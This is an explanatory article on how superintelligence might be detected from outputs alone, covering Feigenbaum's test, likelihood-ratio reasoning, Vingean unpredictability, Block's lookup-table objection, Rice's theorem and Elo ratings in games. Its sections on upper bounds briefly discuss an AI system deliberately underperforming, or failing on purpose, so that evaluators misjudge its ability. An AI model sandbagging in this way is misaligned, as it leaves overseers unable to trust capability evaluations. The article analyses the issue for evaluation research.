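# Detecting superintelligence from behaviour

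## What has to be detected, and from what

Detecting superintelligence from behaviour means telling, from a system's outputs alone, whether its intelligence exceeds that of the best humans. The observer sees answers, moves, proofs or designs, and perhaps how long each one took, but not the mechanism that produced them. The problem descends from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing was asking whether a machine could reach the human level. A test for superintelligence concerns machines above that level, which may be more able than the judge.

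In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (2003) proposed a test in which a judge questions two hidden players, a computer and a member of the US National Academies, such as an astrophysicist. The judge, another Academy member from the same field, poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The test is run in three fields, and the computer passes if the judge in at least one of them cannot reliably identify it. Feigenbaum wrote that a much stronger, "ultraintelligent" computer would, paradoxically, be easy to identify, because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had yet reached. These would stand up when explained and be either correct or interesting enough to test.

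This holds only if the machine shows what it can do, the judge can follow the explanation, and the astrophysicist has no help. Elite scientists, too, reach results that no human had reached before, so one new theory is weak evidence of superintelligence. The judge can learn much more from how often and how quickly such theories come, and in how many fields.

### One domain, or nearly all of them

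A system is *superhuman* in a domain if it performs better than the best humans at a specified kind of task under stated conditions. A *superintelligence* greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this broad definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describing an intellect far ahead of the most gifted people in almost every field, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. A chess program can play far better than any human and still be far from superintelligent.

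Even within a single domain, people use "superhuman" both for systems that outperform every human and for systems that have beaten one champion in a match. In the "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a superhuman system outperforms 100% of humans. The chess engine Stockfish has that rank. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat a top Go professional, are one level lower, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Yet *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), counts AlphaGo as superhuman at Go.

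Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, tried to define superhuman performance precisely for two-player games. The two sides play a repeated contest and swap roles, because a game may favour whoever moves first. One player outperforms the other if its expected payoff is strictly higher however often they repeat the contest. Ismail suggests that 20 repetitions might be enough to find the better player at chess, while backgammon needs more because it uses dice. A general-purpose program counts as superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any, and experts never judge its play to be below average. The second condition is severe, since a single game in which the human outperforms the program refutes the claim. Ismail concedes that the third is partly subjective.

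Breadth alone can also be evidence of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superintelligences because each excels in only one domain. But they remark that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above that level in none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. No individual is an expert in everything. If the same unseen player matched an astrophysicist, a molecular biologist and a computer scientist in their own fields, each judge would have seen only a good colleague, but the three transcripts together would be very hard to attribute to one person.

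### Fast, many or better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A *quality* superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot.

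An observer who sees only outputs may be unable to tell a large group of experts from a single expert-level mind running much faster. Suppose a problem splits into 1,000 independent parts, each a day's work for an expert. A thousand experts finish in a day, plus the time they need to combine the parts. One expert-level mind running a thousand times faster also finishes in a day, so the observer sees the same answer after about the same delay.

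A fast mind has an advantage over a team of experts when each step of the work needs the result of the step before, because its speed helps with every step while the extra experts mostly wait. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one. Teams also lose time to communication. They do bring diverse knowledge and approaches, though *Superintelligence 5* notes that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

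Response times on strictly sequential problems carry information that the answers lack. Without response times, a speed superintelligence looks like a human who had more time. The distinction between speed and quality is also less clear in principle, because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation that a machine can.

Bostrom also argued that each form could in time develop the technology to create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same even where their immediate strengths differ. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, found this an odd conclusion about intelligence that is merely much faster. The dispute matters less for detection, because an examiner who sets a task with a deadline measures what a system can do by then, not what it might build later.

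### Compared with which humans

A system's *comparison class* is the humans an observer compares it with: one expert, the best individual, a team, or people with tools and unlimited time. The choice of class can change whether the system counts as superhuman. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 hard problems in a week. It is superhuman compared with the best single specialist, who solves 40 in the same week, but not compared with twenty specialists working together, who solve 75. The single specialist might also solve 75, given a year and a computer-algebra program.

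Writers differ widely on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. Bostrom in 1998 compared the system with individual brains. He said that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, although they can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and in many fields perform much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead defines superintelligence by intellectual feats beyond any human "or even collection of humans".

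Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar. To meet it, a system must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010, because people can do more with better tools. Without some limit on tools, the experts could in theory build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

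One way to turn such a comparison into a measurement appears in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a preprint that pits an agent against expert ensembles under identical constraints. For each family of tasks it defines a margin

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the agent's and the experts' work, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The agent counts as superhuman in a family when $m$ reaches a threshold such as 2, and its coverage is the share of families in which it does so.

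This margin measures confidence that a gap exists and is a poor guide to the gap's size. Suppose the agent leads by one point on a 100-point scale and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 tasks, $m$ is 0.5 and the agent fails, but with 2,500 tasks the same lead gives an $m$ of 2.5 and the agent passes. This test can support the claim that the agent is better than the experts, but showing that it "greatly exceeds" them requires a separate measure of how much better it is.

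The stated conditions should also include what access each player has to the other. Ismail proves that no superhuman general program, in the sense defined above, can exist if a rational human may read its source code while the program cannot simulate the human's brain. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop or to let a shared pot grow. In experiments, people usually let it grow for a while. A program that stops at once earns less than ordinary people do, so experts would judge its play below average. If the program continues, a human who has read the code knows when it will stop and can stop just before. The proof fails if the human may not read the code, even though the program is equally capable in both cases.

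### At least, at most, and by whom

Behaviour can provide evidence about three separate questions: whether a player's ability is at least a given level, whether it is at most that level, and whether the player is a machine or a human. The judge in Feigenbaum's test answers only the third. If the judge cannot tell the players apart, the computer's answers look like a colleague's, but it might have been able to give better ones. If the judge does pick out the computer, the reason may be that its answers were better, worse or just oddly phrased. A judge could identify a pocket calculator as a machine within seconds, for example, but that would not show that it was superintelligent.

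A success sets a *lower bound on ability*, meaning that whoever produced the answer can do at least this much. The bound can fail if they guessed luckily, had seen the answer before or got help, so a careful examiner varies the problems and controls the conditions. It also applies to a narrower range of tasks than people tend to assume. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what we should say of a chess computer that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur. The win still shows that the machine can play at that level in games like that one. One game cannot show whether it is "good at chess", which depends on how it fares across many opponents and positions.

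An *upper bound on ability*, evidence that a system can do no more than this, is much harder to get. A failure provides one only if the system was trying. Burden draws on an account of capability that explains why. On this account, a model has the capability to do something if it succeeds when its output is best described as directed at doing that thing, so a wrong answer from a system whose output was directed elsewhere is not evidence about the capability. Deliberate underperformance is the obvious worry, but a failure can also mislead without any such intent. Burden's example is a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, at least partly because it cannot read.

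Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities face this asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities but, under the current paradigm, cannot establish upper bounds. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives a supporting reason: models sometimes have capabilities that the research community has not noticed. An examiner who finds no sign of an ability may have asked the question badly. Repeated failure under varied prompts is some evidence of a limit if there is good reason to think the system was trying to succeed, but the score cannot prove that it was.

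### How much one answer should move the observer

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of behaviour favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the behaviour under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then gives the update:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, that the hidden player is superhuman in astrophysics rather than a single elite astrophysicist. The judge poses a problem that such an astrophysicist would solve within an hour 5% of the time and a superhuman system 60% of the time. (All the figures are invented.) The player solves it. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12, so the odds rise to 12 to 99, about 11%. The table extends the calculation to further successes on unrelated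 problems of the same difficulty. In its last column, the alternative to a superhuman system is a hidden team that would solve each problem 40% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

| Problems solved | Probability of superhuman, against one astrophysicist | Probability of superhuman, against a team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 59% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 3.3% |

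The same three answers are near-conclusive evidence in one column and almost no evidence in the other. The ratio compares only the hypotheses the observer lists, so an observer who forgot about the team would be confident because the team was missing from the list.

Multiplying ratios also assumes that the successes are independent. If all three problems can be solved with the same trick, an astrophysicist who has solved the first will probably solve the rest, so the later successes add little evidence.

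How much a failure lowers the probability that a system is superhuman depends on whether the system tried. A superhuman system that tries fails 40% of the time and the astrophysicist fails 95% of the time, so one failure multiplies the odds by about 0.42 and lowers the probability from 1% to roughly 0.4%. If the superhuman system would fail on purpose as often as the astrophysicist fails while trying, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

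Two features of tests limit how large these ratios can get. The first is the *ceiling effect*, where a test loses its power to distinguish between takers who all score at or near its maximum. Burden notes that two systems with 99% on the same test may differ in capability. If a top human and a superhuman system would both solve a problem 99% of the time, solving it gives a ratio of 1. The second is the *answer key*, the set of answers the examiner already holds to be correct and marks against. It lets the examiner score an answer without making a new judgment, but a test taker whose answer is better than the one in the key loses the mark.

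## Arguments for and against inferring intelligence from outputs

### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

An observer who doesn't know the correct answers can still recognise superior skill when the final result is easy to score. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case with chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player watches the former world champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and can't see any difference in quality between their moves. If she has to predict what either man will play, she can only name the move that looks best to her, so she would name the same move for both. Her belief that Kasparov is better is instead a prediction that he will win.

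Yudkowsky answers that the observer's belief is about how the game will end. She expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov, and the probability she assigns to all such positions together measures how much better she thinks he is. There are an enormous number of them, but they exclude draws and wins for Mr. G, so the result can be evidence against her belief.

A short calculation shows how such a belief gains or loses support. Suppose one spectator gives Kasparov a 75% chance of winning each game and another thinks the players are equal (draws are left out for simplicity). Kasparov wins eight games out of ten. The likelihood ratio between the two views is

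$$\frac{0.75^8 \times 0.25^2}{0.5^{10}} \approx 6.4,$$

so the results favour the first spectator by about six to one, although neither spectator understood the moves. Elo ratings, numbers fitted to game results so that the difference between two players predicts their expected score, rest on the same idea. Eight wins against Mr. G suggest only that Kasparov is better than Mr. G, however.

The argument also works outside games. In Yudkowsky's second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to Yudkowsky. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere and took a completely different route. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city.

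The observer therefore has to know the goal. Suppose Kasparov has taken a bribe to lose, and he loses every game. A spectator who assumes that he wants to win will conclude that he is weak. A spectator who knows about the bribe will see that he is achieving his goal, but this is poor evidence of skill, because losing at chess is easy. The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever happened was what the player wanted, which makes every player look infallible.

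In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that an observer who doesn't know a system's goal must use some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer how capable the system is. The two guesses together must then predict further outcomes well enough to justify assuming that a mind is at work at all. For example, someone watching an unfamiliar board game might notice over five games that one player always ends up surrounding the other's largest piece. She can guess that this is the aim and test the guess on the next five games. She should not count the first five again as full evidence of skill, because she chose the goal to fit them.

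An observer can sometimes recognise a means without knowing the end it serves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on an explanatory website, imagines that humans find a giant alien machine. They see superconducting cables and infer that these carry electricity efficiently. Since efficient power is useful for almost any purpose, they conclude that a capable designer built the machine for some purpose. The entry suggests that we might even infer superhuman intelligence in this way. That inference seems hasty, because cables better than any human engineers can make might come either from superhuman designers or from designers of ordinary ability who had been improving them for ten thousand years.

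### Pinballs and thermostats

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected in the comments that the pattern it describes, unpredictable steps leading to a predictable result, is too common to indicate intelligence. One commenter suggested that gravity would count as intelligent by this standard, because everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers.

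Several replies found differences between the pinball and Kasparov. An observer who knows the chance of each bounce can work out where the ball will end up without supposing that it has a goal, but the spectator can't predict Kasparov's win from her probabilities for his individual moves unless she also assumes that he is trying to win. Another commenter noted that water never flows a little way uphill to flow a long way down later, whereas a chess player may give up a piece now to win the game in thirty moves. A third proposed raising the hole or putting a barrier in front of it, in which case the ball would come to rest somewhere else.

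The thermostat is a harder case, because it does compensate for disturbances. With it set to 20°C, an observer can predict the room's temperature for weeks, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter who raised this example, a defender of control theory, saw nothing strange in it. On this view, Kasparov and the driver are control systems too. They choose each action to suit the circumstances, so the result stays the same while the actions vary. An observer can use this pattern to detect a control system inside a sealed box.

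This objection seems right, and it narrows what Yudkowsky's argument can prove. A reliable outcome reached by unpredictable steps is evidence that something is steering towards it, but a simple device can do that. Evidence of high intelligence has to come from how hard the outcome was to reach. The thermostat controls one quantity with one switch, and it will let the room go cold if a lamp warms its sensor. Kasparov, by contrast, wins against a grandmaster who is doing everything he can to stop him.

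### What a surprising move shows

"Vingean uncertainty" means being sure of the result an agent will achieve but unsure of the steps it will take. The term honours the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about minds far more intelligent than his own. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents this as a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

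A commenter on Arbital's entry pointed out that a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and so predict each move without being any good at chess. The principle still holds if the observer has to predict unaided and in the time the game allows. Yampolskiy also states that his proof concerns precise and consistent prediction, and that an observer may still predict a system's behaviour better than chance.

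The principle is useful for detection when prediction succeeds. If a judge can predict every move, unaided and in time, the play she has seen is no better than her own could be. This sets an upper bound on the player's performance, though perhaps not on its ability, since the player may have been holding back. Failed predictions do not set a lower bound, because a player can be unpredictable without being good.

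Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move, such as 5% each if there are 20 and she has no idea which it will choose. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. She therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves on any turn, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Her probabilities for single moves do not reflect her belief that Deep Blue's moves lead towards a win, because she cannot work out where each move would lead.

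Suppose that one of the players sacrifices its queen, a move to which its opponent had assigned a probability of 1%. Deep Blue plays only the move that its calculations rate highest, so if it makes the sacrifice, the move is probably better than she had thought and her own prospects are worse. If RandomBlue makes the sacrifice, it has randomly picked a move that she rightly considered bad. If she does not know which player she is facing, she cannot tell what the surprising move means until she sees its results. Yudkowsky's companion essay *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), which Yampolskiy quotes, describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Random play makes the actions unpredictable without making a win predictable.

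Some systems are hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with being more capable than people. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls a system uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. The standard example is a system smarter than they are. But a program that is less competent than humans overall may also be uncontainable if it searches options they rarely consider, and Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms involve programs of this kind. A strange answer that works on one problem is therefore weak evidence that a system is more capable than people in general.

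Some domains leave no room for superhuman play. In noughts and crosses, a human who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so a perfect opponent can only draw. No number of such games could reveal a superintelligence. This is an extreme form of the ceiling effect.

In a stronger form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century. That person would understand running cool river water over a surface, but lacks the physics to see why the sketch is clever. A judge who scores plans by how sensible they look would therefore score the river water higher. If somebody built the air conditioner and switched it on, the judge could tell that it worked just by feeling the air. A working result can therefore reveal an ability that is not apparent from the plan, provided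 that the judge can tell whether the result is good.

### Counting how rare the outcome was

The thermostat raised the problem of how to measure the difficulty of an outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a quantity that starts from two things: a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and a way of counting those outcomes. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes and $x$ is the one the system reached, its optimisation power in bits is

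$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes in } \Omega \text{ at least as good as } x}{\text{number of outcomes in } \Omega}.$$

The second-best outcome of eight scores $-\log_2(2/8)$, or 2 bits. The forum post *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an outcome that only one in a million would match, which scores 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

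The score in bits depends heavily on how the observer counts and ranks outcomes. For example, a program might find the shortest round trip through ten cities. There are 181,440 different round trips, so if each counts as one outcome and only one is shortest, the program scores about 17.5 bits. If the observer instead sorts the trips by length into 20 bands and counts each band as one outcome, the same trip scores $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. If the observer ranks individual trips by scenery instead of length, and half of them are at least as scenic as the shortest one, the same trip scores 1 bit.

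A score in bits also doesn't measure how much better an outcome is. *How to measure optimisation power* describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Such a system would have an enormous score but almost no practical advantage.

The formula also leaves out the effort of the search. A process that tries solutions at random has about a 63% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million target within a million tries, and it scores 20 bits when it does. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to this, and to the formula ignoring the shape of the problem. A climber who only walks uphill will reach the top of a single hill but may get stuck on a minor summit in a range, even though the highest point may be equally rare in both. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target and that human impressiveness needs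 a more complicated measure. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes into account the efficiency of the search and the variety of domains. Efficiency also helps to distinguish intelligence from wealth, since a rich person can reach very unlikely outcomes by paying other people to bring them about.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser produced the outcome, because the score measures how unlikely chance is to produce an outcome that good. One commenter objected that this considers only one side of the likelihood ratio. If the observer knows that any optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries.

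The same objection applies with more force to superintelligence, where nobody seriously proposes chance as the alternative. Suppose an expert usually reaches the best millionth of possible designs (20 bits) and a hidden player submits one from the best billionth (30 bits). The observer needs to know how often experts reach 30 bits, which the formula does not supply. She could compare the design with human designs instead of random ones. If one in 1,000 expert attempts is as good as the player's, the design scores about 10 bits relative to experts, which is far more informative than 30 bits relative to chance. With only 1,000 attempts on record, though, she cannot use rank alone to distinguish a design slightly better than all of them from one that is vastly better, because either would rank first.

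### An unintelligent machine with intelligent answers

The philosopher Ned Block rejected the inference from behaviour to intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), arguing that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one of them was intelligent.

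The philosopher Pruss (2024) describes how a machine that looks up its answers would work in Turing's test. Pruss assumes that for every possible conversation up to a given point, there is a fact about what a certain person, Alice, would say next. The machine stores a list of all these conversations, each with Alice's reply. When the judge asks a question, the machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the reply beside it. It does exactly as well as Alice, although it only matches text against a list.

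The list would be impossibly long. Suppose the judge speaks 20 times and chooses each time among only 1,000 possible sentences. The number of complete sequences is

$$1{,}000^{20} = (10^3)^{20} = 10^{60}.$$

The machine's replies add no entries, because the earlier questions determine each reply. A store with as many atoms as the Sun, roughly $10^{57}$, would have to hold a thousand entries in each atom. Seven more turns would bring the number of entries to $10^{81}$, about ten times the usual estimate for the atoms in the observable universe. A real judge has far more than 1,000 sentences to choose from. Shieber, a computer scientist who has written several replies to Block, recalls Block's own example of a judge who asks the machine to talk nonsense, a request the list must also cover.

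In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates how long a Turing test a physically possible machine could pass by looking up memorized replies. He had earlier derived a limit from the age of the universe. Communication time makes the limit much shorter, because a larger store has more distant entries and no signal can travel faster than light. His summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at no more than a few seconds of conversation.

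This supports the reply that a system that fits in a building and copes with hours of unpredictable questioning cannot contain a complete list of answers, so it must generate them by some method far smaller than the list. For example, a table of products for all pairs of numbers of up to ten digits needs about $10^{20}$ entries, but the method of long multiplication fits on a page.

The arithmetic example also shows the reply's main weakness. A pocket calculator is compact and correctly answers questions nobody has ever asked it, but few people would call it intelligent. A system's compactness rules out a complete table but does not show that the method it uses instead is intelligent, let alone superhuman.

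A system could also use a partial table. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires Block's program to be exhaustive rather than rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That requirement is fair in the philosophical argument, but an examiner cannot impose it on the systems she tests. If she always draws from the same 500 published questions, a table with 500 entries gets full marks. The astronomical size of a full table makes lookup impractical only if she asks questions that nobody could have listed beforehand.

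Block can also accept Shieber's physics and keep his own conclusion, because his claim is about what intelligence is, and a machine that could exist only in a larger universe may still be a counterexample to a definition. But an observer in this universe who wants to know what probably produced a set of answers can give a table of $10^{60}$ entries a probability of practically zero. The compactness reply does, however, rely on slightly more than outputs, since she has to know something about the size of the machine and the speed of light.

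Block's machine would also need a source for its entries. Alice's replies can make it perform as well as Alice. For it to outperform every human on new problems, something would have to work out the superhuman answers and put them in the table. In practice, barring lucky guesses, such answers would be evidence of superhuman ability somewhere in the table's history, even if the machine had none. If "superhuman" means only performing better than the best humans, the machine itself would qualify, but those who share Block's view can accept this and still deny that it is intelligent.

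### Does undecidability rule out a test?

A mathematical objection is that it may be impossible to recognise superintelligence reliably, even with the full text of the program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, warn that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They base this on Rice's theorem (1953), which builds on Turing's proof that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

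Rice's theorem extends this to what programs compute. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Superintelligence, judged by outputs, is one such property. Given a superintelligent program $S$ and any program $T$, we can write a new program that first runs $T$ and then, if $T$ stops, answers every question exactly as $S$ would. If $T$ runs forever, the new program never answers anything, so it is superintelligent, judged by its outputs, only if $T$ stops. A perfect detector of superintelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector exists. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction to show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm humans.

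In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Fox (2024) argues that Rice's theorem has been misapplied to intelligence. The theorem covers only traits that Fox calls *semantic*, which depend entirely on which output a program gives for each input. Other traits, which Fox calls *syntactic*, can differ between programs with identical outputs, as running time does.

Fox thinks superintelligence depends on speed. He suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had needed a year to answer each question. A superintelligence must also outperform humans at every intellectual activity, including fast ones such as bullet chess, in which players have very little time for the whole game. He therefore conjectures that there is some computable limit on running time, depending on the length of the input, that every superintelligent program meets.

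If the conjecture is true, Rice's theorem no longer settles the question, because superintelligence would be a syntactic trait and the theorem does not apply to those. Adding enough loops that do nothing would make a superintelligent program too slow to meet the limit without changing its outputs. Two programs with identical outputs could therefore differ in whether they are superintelligent.

This does not prove that a perfect detector exists. Fox shows that some syntactic traits are undecidable too, for example having a given number of internal states and stopping on every input. He also proves a more general criterion. A program with a given trait is padding-proof if every program with the same outputs also has the trait. The trait is undecidable if some of the programs that have it are padding-proof and a finite, nonzero number are not. Nobody has shown that superintelligence meets this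 criterion. Fox concludes that superintelligence "may well be decidable", and that the question will stay open until someone defines intelligence precisely enough to settle it.

Even if Alfonseca and colleagues were right, their result would apply only to a procedure that has to work for every possible program. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which deals mainly with safety. They note that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Some programs are also predictable, for example one that prints a single harmless sentence and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate methods, with a small error rate, for judging whether a machine is harmful.

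Limiting the test removes the undecidability. If an examiner fixes a maximum length for each problem, a deadline for each answer and a way to mark it, there are only finitely many problems, and the deadline means she never has to wait to find out whether the program will stop. In principle she could set every problem and count the successes, restarting the system each time so that earlier problems do not affect it. But there may be $10^{60}$ problems, which would make this impractical for the same reason that Block's machine is.

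An evaluator can use random sampling to test a system on a collection of problems too large to try in full. If she draws 400 problems and the system solves 300, she can estimate its success rate on the whole collection at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 79%. The width of the interval barely depends on whether the collection holds a million problems or $10^{60}$. If the best humans solve 40% of the same problems under the same conditions, she has good evidence, without reading the system's program, that it is superhuman at this kind of problem. However, she must be able to mark the answers, which becomes difficult when the system is better at the problems than she is, and her estimate covers only the collection she sampled.

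## How superhuman strength was established in games

In chess and Go, the rules decide who won, so an examiner never has to judge play that is better than her own. Machines passed the best humans at both games, but people were surprised by some of what their measurements had missed.

### Ratings above every human

The Elo system predicts scores from ratings. If a player's rating is $d$ points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

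$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}.$$

With a deficit of 70 points, $10^{d/400}$ is about 1.5, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/2.5, or 0.40. With a deficit of 800 points, $10^{d/400}$ is 100, so the expected score is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games.

The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, published by the chess website Lichess, reports that the grandmaster scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of Leela, an open-source engine. This corresponds to a rating deficit of 400 points, but only against that version at that speed. Lichess estimated that Leela would have avoided one of its blunders if it had thought for a quarter of a second.

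Once engines are far enough ahead of humans, games against humans can no longer rank them. Suppose the best human has a rating of 2,850 and two engines have true ratings of 3,450 and 3,650. The human can expect about three points in a hundred games against the first engine and one against the second, and a few lucky draws could hide the difference. Testers got round this ceiling effect by playing engines against each other. In a match between these two, the stronger engine can expect 76 points out of 100. A new engine gets its rating from games against slightly weaker engines, whose ratings come from games against weaker ones still, and so on down to programs that humans could sometimes beat.

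The top of this scale therefore depends on an inference. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that Elo ratings are valid only for the pool of players who produced them. To extend ratings from the human pool to the best engines, testers have to assume that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

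### A loser who cannot see why he lost

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about a man who rejects this assumption. Mr Humman, a club player, thinks he has a 40% chance of beating Mr Assi, a visiting International Master. Tessa, who lives in the same town as Humman, looks up the numbers. An International Master has a rating of at least 2,400, so Humman would need a rating of about 2,330 to have that chance, and his is far lower.

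Humman loses to Assi, who is playing two other people at the same time and editing an essay between moves. Humman thinks the game is open until Assi takes his last rook. He has no way of foreseeing this, so he attributes the result to luck. But Assi is holding back. He answers Humman's attacks with good moves but doesn't exploit the many holes in Humman's position, so that the game will last long enough for Humman to learn from it.

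Humman admits that Assi plays faster and can manage several boards at once, because he has seen him do it, but he cannot imagine that Assi's moves are better. He believes that there is a "top tier" of players who have learned all the key ideas of chess, that he belongs to it, and that nobody in it is truly better than anyone else. He later says the same about minds and concludes that nothing could be more intelligent than a human.

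The spectator in Yudkowsky's earlier essay could not tell Kasparov's moves from a lesser grandmaster's either, but she relied on the results. Humman explains the results away one at a time. Luck is a reasonable explanation for a single loss. Leaving out draws, a player with a 40% chance of winning each game loses most games, but would lose ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. Humman avoids collecting that evidence by no longer playing the town's champion, who kept beating him.

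Humman's one serious argument is that chess players have different strengths, so a single number must leave something out. Tessa replies that a rating is a prediction of results, not a description of what is inside a player's head, and that it works because comparisons between clearly unequal players are mostly transitive. She imagines an arrow for every chess position, pointing towards whichever of two players would choose the better move there. The weaker player may be better in some positions, but perhaps 90% of the arrows point towards the stronger one.

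One commenter thought that this assumes its conclusion, because whether a move is good might depend on the opponent. A move could be strong against cautious players and weak against aggressive ones. If chess were mostly like that, players would beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and ratings would predict little.

### Where styles beat one another in circles

The same commenter found an answer in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* by Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020). Their model has the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that skill level beat one another in cycles. It is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and widest in the middle, where equally skilled players can have many different styles. It narrows again towards the top, where results depend mostly on skill.

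Czarnecki and colleagues tested the model on nine games that people play. They could not examine every strategy, since even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ of them. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different strengths and with different random choices, including some programs that tried to lose. They played these players against one another and sorted them into layers. The top layer contains the players used in a mixture that no single player can beat on average. They then removed that layer and repeated the procedure to find the next. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies fall into one layer, while in a game with a strict ranking, every layer holds a single player. In the real games, the layers were largest at middling skill and smaller towards both extremes of skill, but the top layer for Go on a three-by-three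 board still contained more than one style.

They also proved that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The proof uses players who spend their first moves only on signalling a serial number to each other. Each player then looks up which of the two numbers should win, and both play to produce that result. The list can name any winner for each pair, so it can be written to put all the players in one cycle where each beats the next. No human plays like this, and such strategies would be weak against ordinary opponents, so these cycles belong in the wide middle of the spinning top.

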